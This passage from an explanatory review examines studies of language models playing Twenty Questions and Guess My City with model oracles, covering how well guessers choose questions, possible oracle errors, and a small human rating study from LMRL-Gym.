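The researchers also looked at the questions that the reasoning models considered but did not ask. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted these from the written reasoning, and the researchers calculated how much each would have gained. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered 9.7 questions per turn and chose the best one 19 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a random choice. Qwen3-30B considered 7.6 and chose the best one 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for a random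 choice.

These figures probably understate how well the models choose questions. With the list shown, the best question gained 1.40 bits on average for the larger model and 1.11 for the smaller one, but a yes-or-no question cannot have an expected gain above 1 bit. The calculation must therefore use the actual target, so the best question is often a lucky guess at the city's name, which a guesser cannot recognise as the best question in advance.

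The results provide some indirect evidence that mistakes by the oracle or the pruner rarely made guessers lose on these famous cities, at least when the guessers could see the list. With the list shown, five of the six guessers won all their games, 600 in total. If such mistakes had caused a loss in even one game in a hundred, about six losses would be expected. But the oracle also announces the win, so a game that it ended by mistake would be counted as a win.

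### People as judges and as oracles

The human study in LMRL-Gym does not test the oracle's accuracy. Abdulhai and colleagues had the 16 participants rate the naturalness of 18 conversations from 1 to 5, half of them from GPT and half from the Monte Carlo model. The results for each task are more informative than the overall comparison mentioned earlier:

| Task | GPT: ratings of 3 or more | Monte Carlo model: ratings of 3 or more |
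|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 44% | 53% |
| Guess My City | 51% | 49% |
| Car Dealer | 71% | 73% |

Both sources seemed less natural in the guessing games than in the car sales. The percentages fit 45 ratings per cell, which would be three conversations rated by 15 people. One participant's ratings may therefore be missing. With so few ratings, the nine-point difference in Twenty Questions could easily be chance.

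A natural-sounding conversation can also contain false answers, and a strange question can be informative. The paper includes one game in which a person plays the guesser and identifies a football with the seventh question. Earlier in the game, the oracle answers that people don't bounce the item, which is reasonable for an American football but not for a round one. One game is too little evidence to judge the oracle's accuracy, but it shows how answers based on a typical case can mislead a person too.

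Training with people as oracles would avoid some of these problems, but the methods need far more than the roughly 100 conversations that Zhou and colleagues consider feasible. One round of ArCHer's training on Twenty Questions takes more than that. ΔBelief-RL compares 16 games about each target, so 100 conversations would cover only six targets, and someone would have to answer questions about the same object 16 times.
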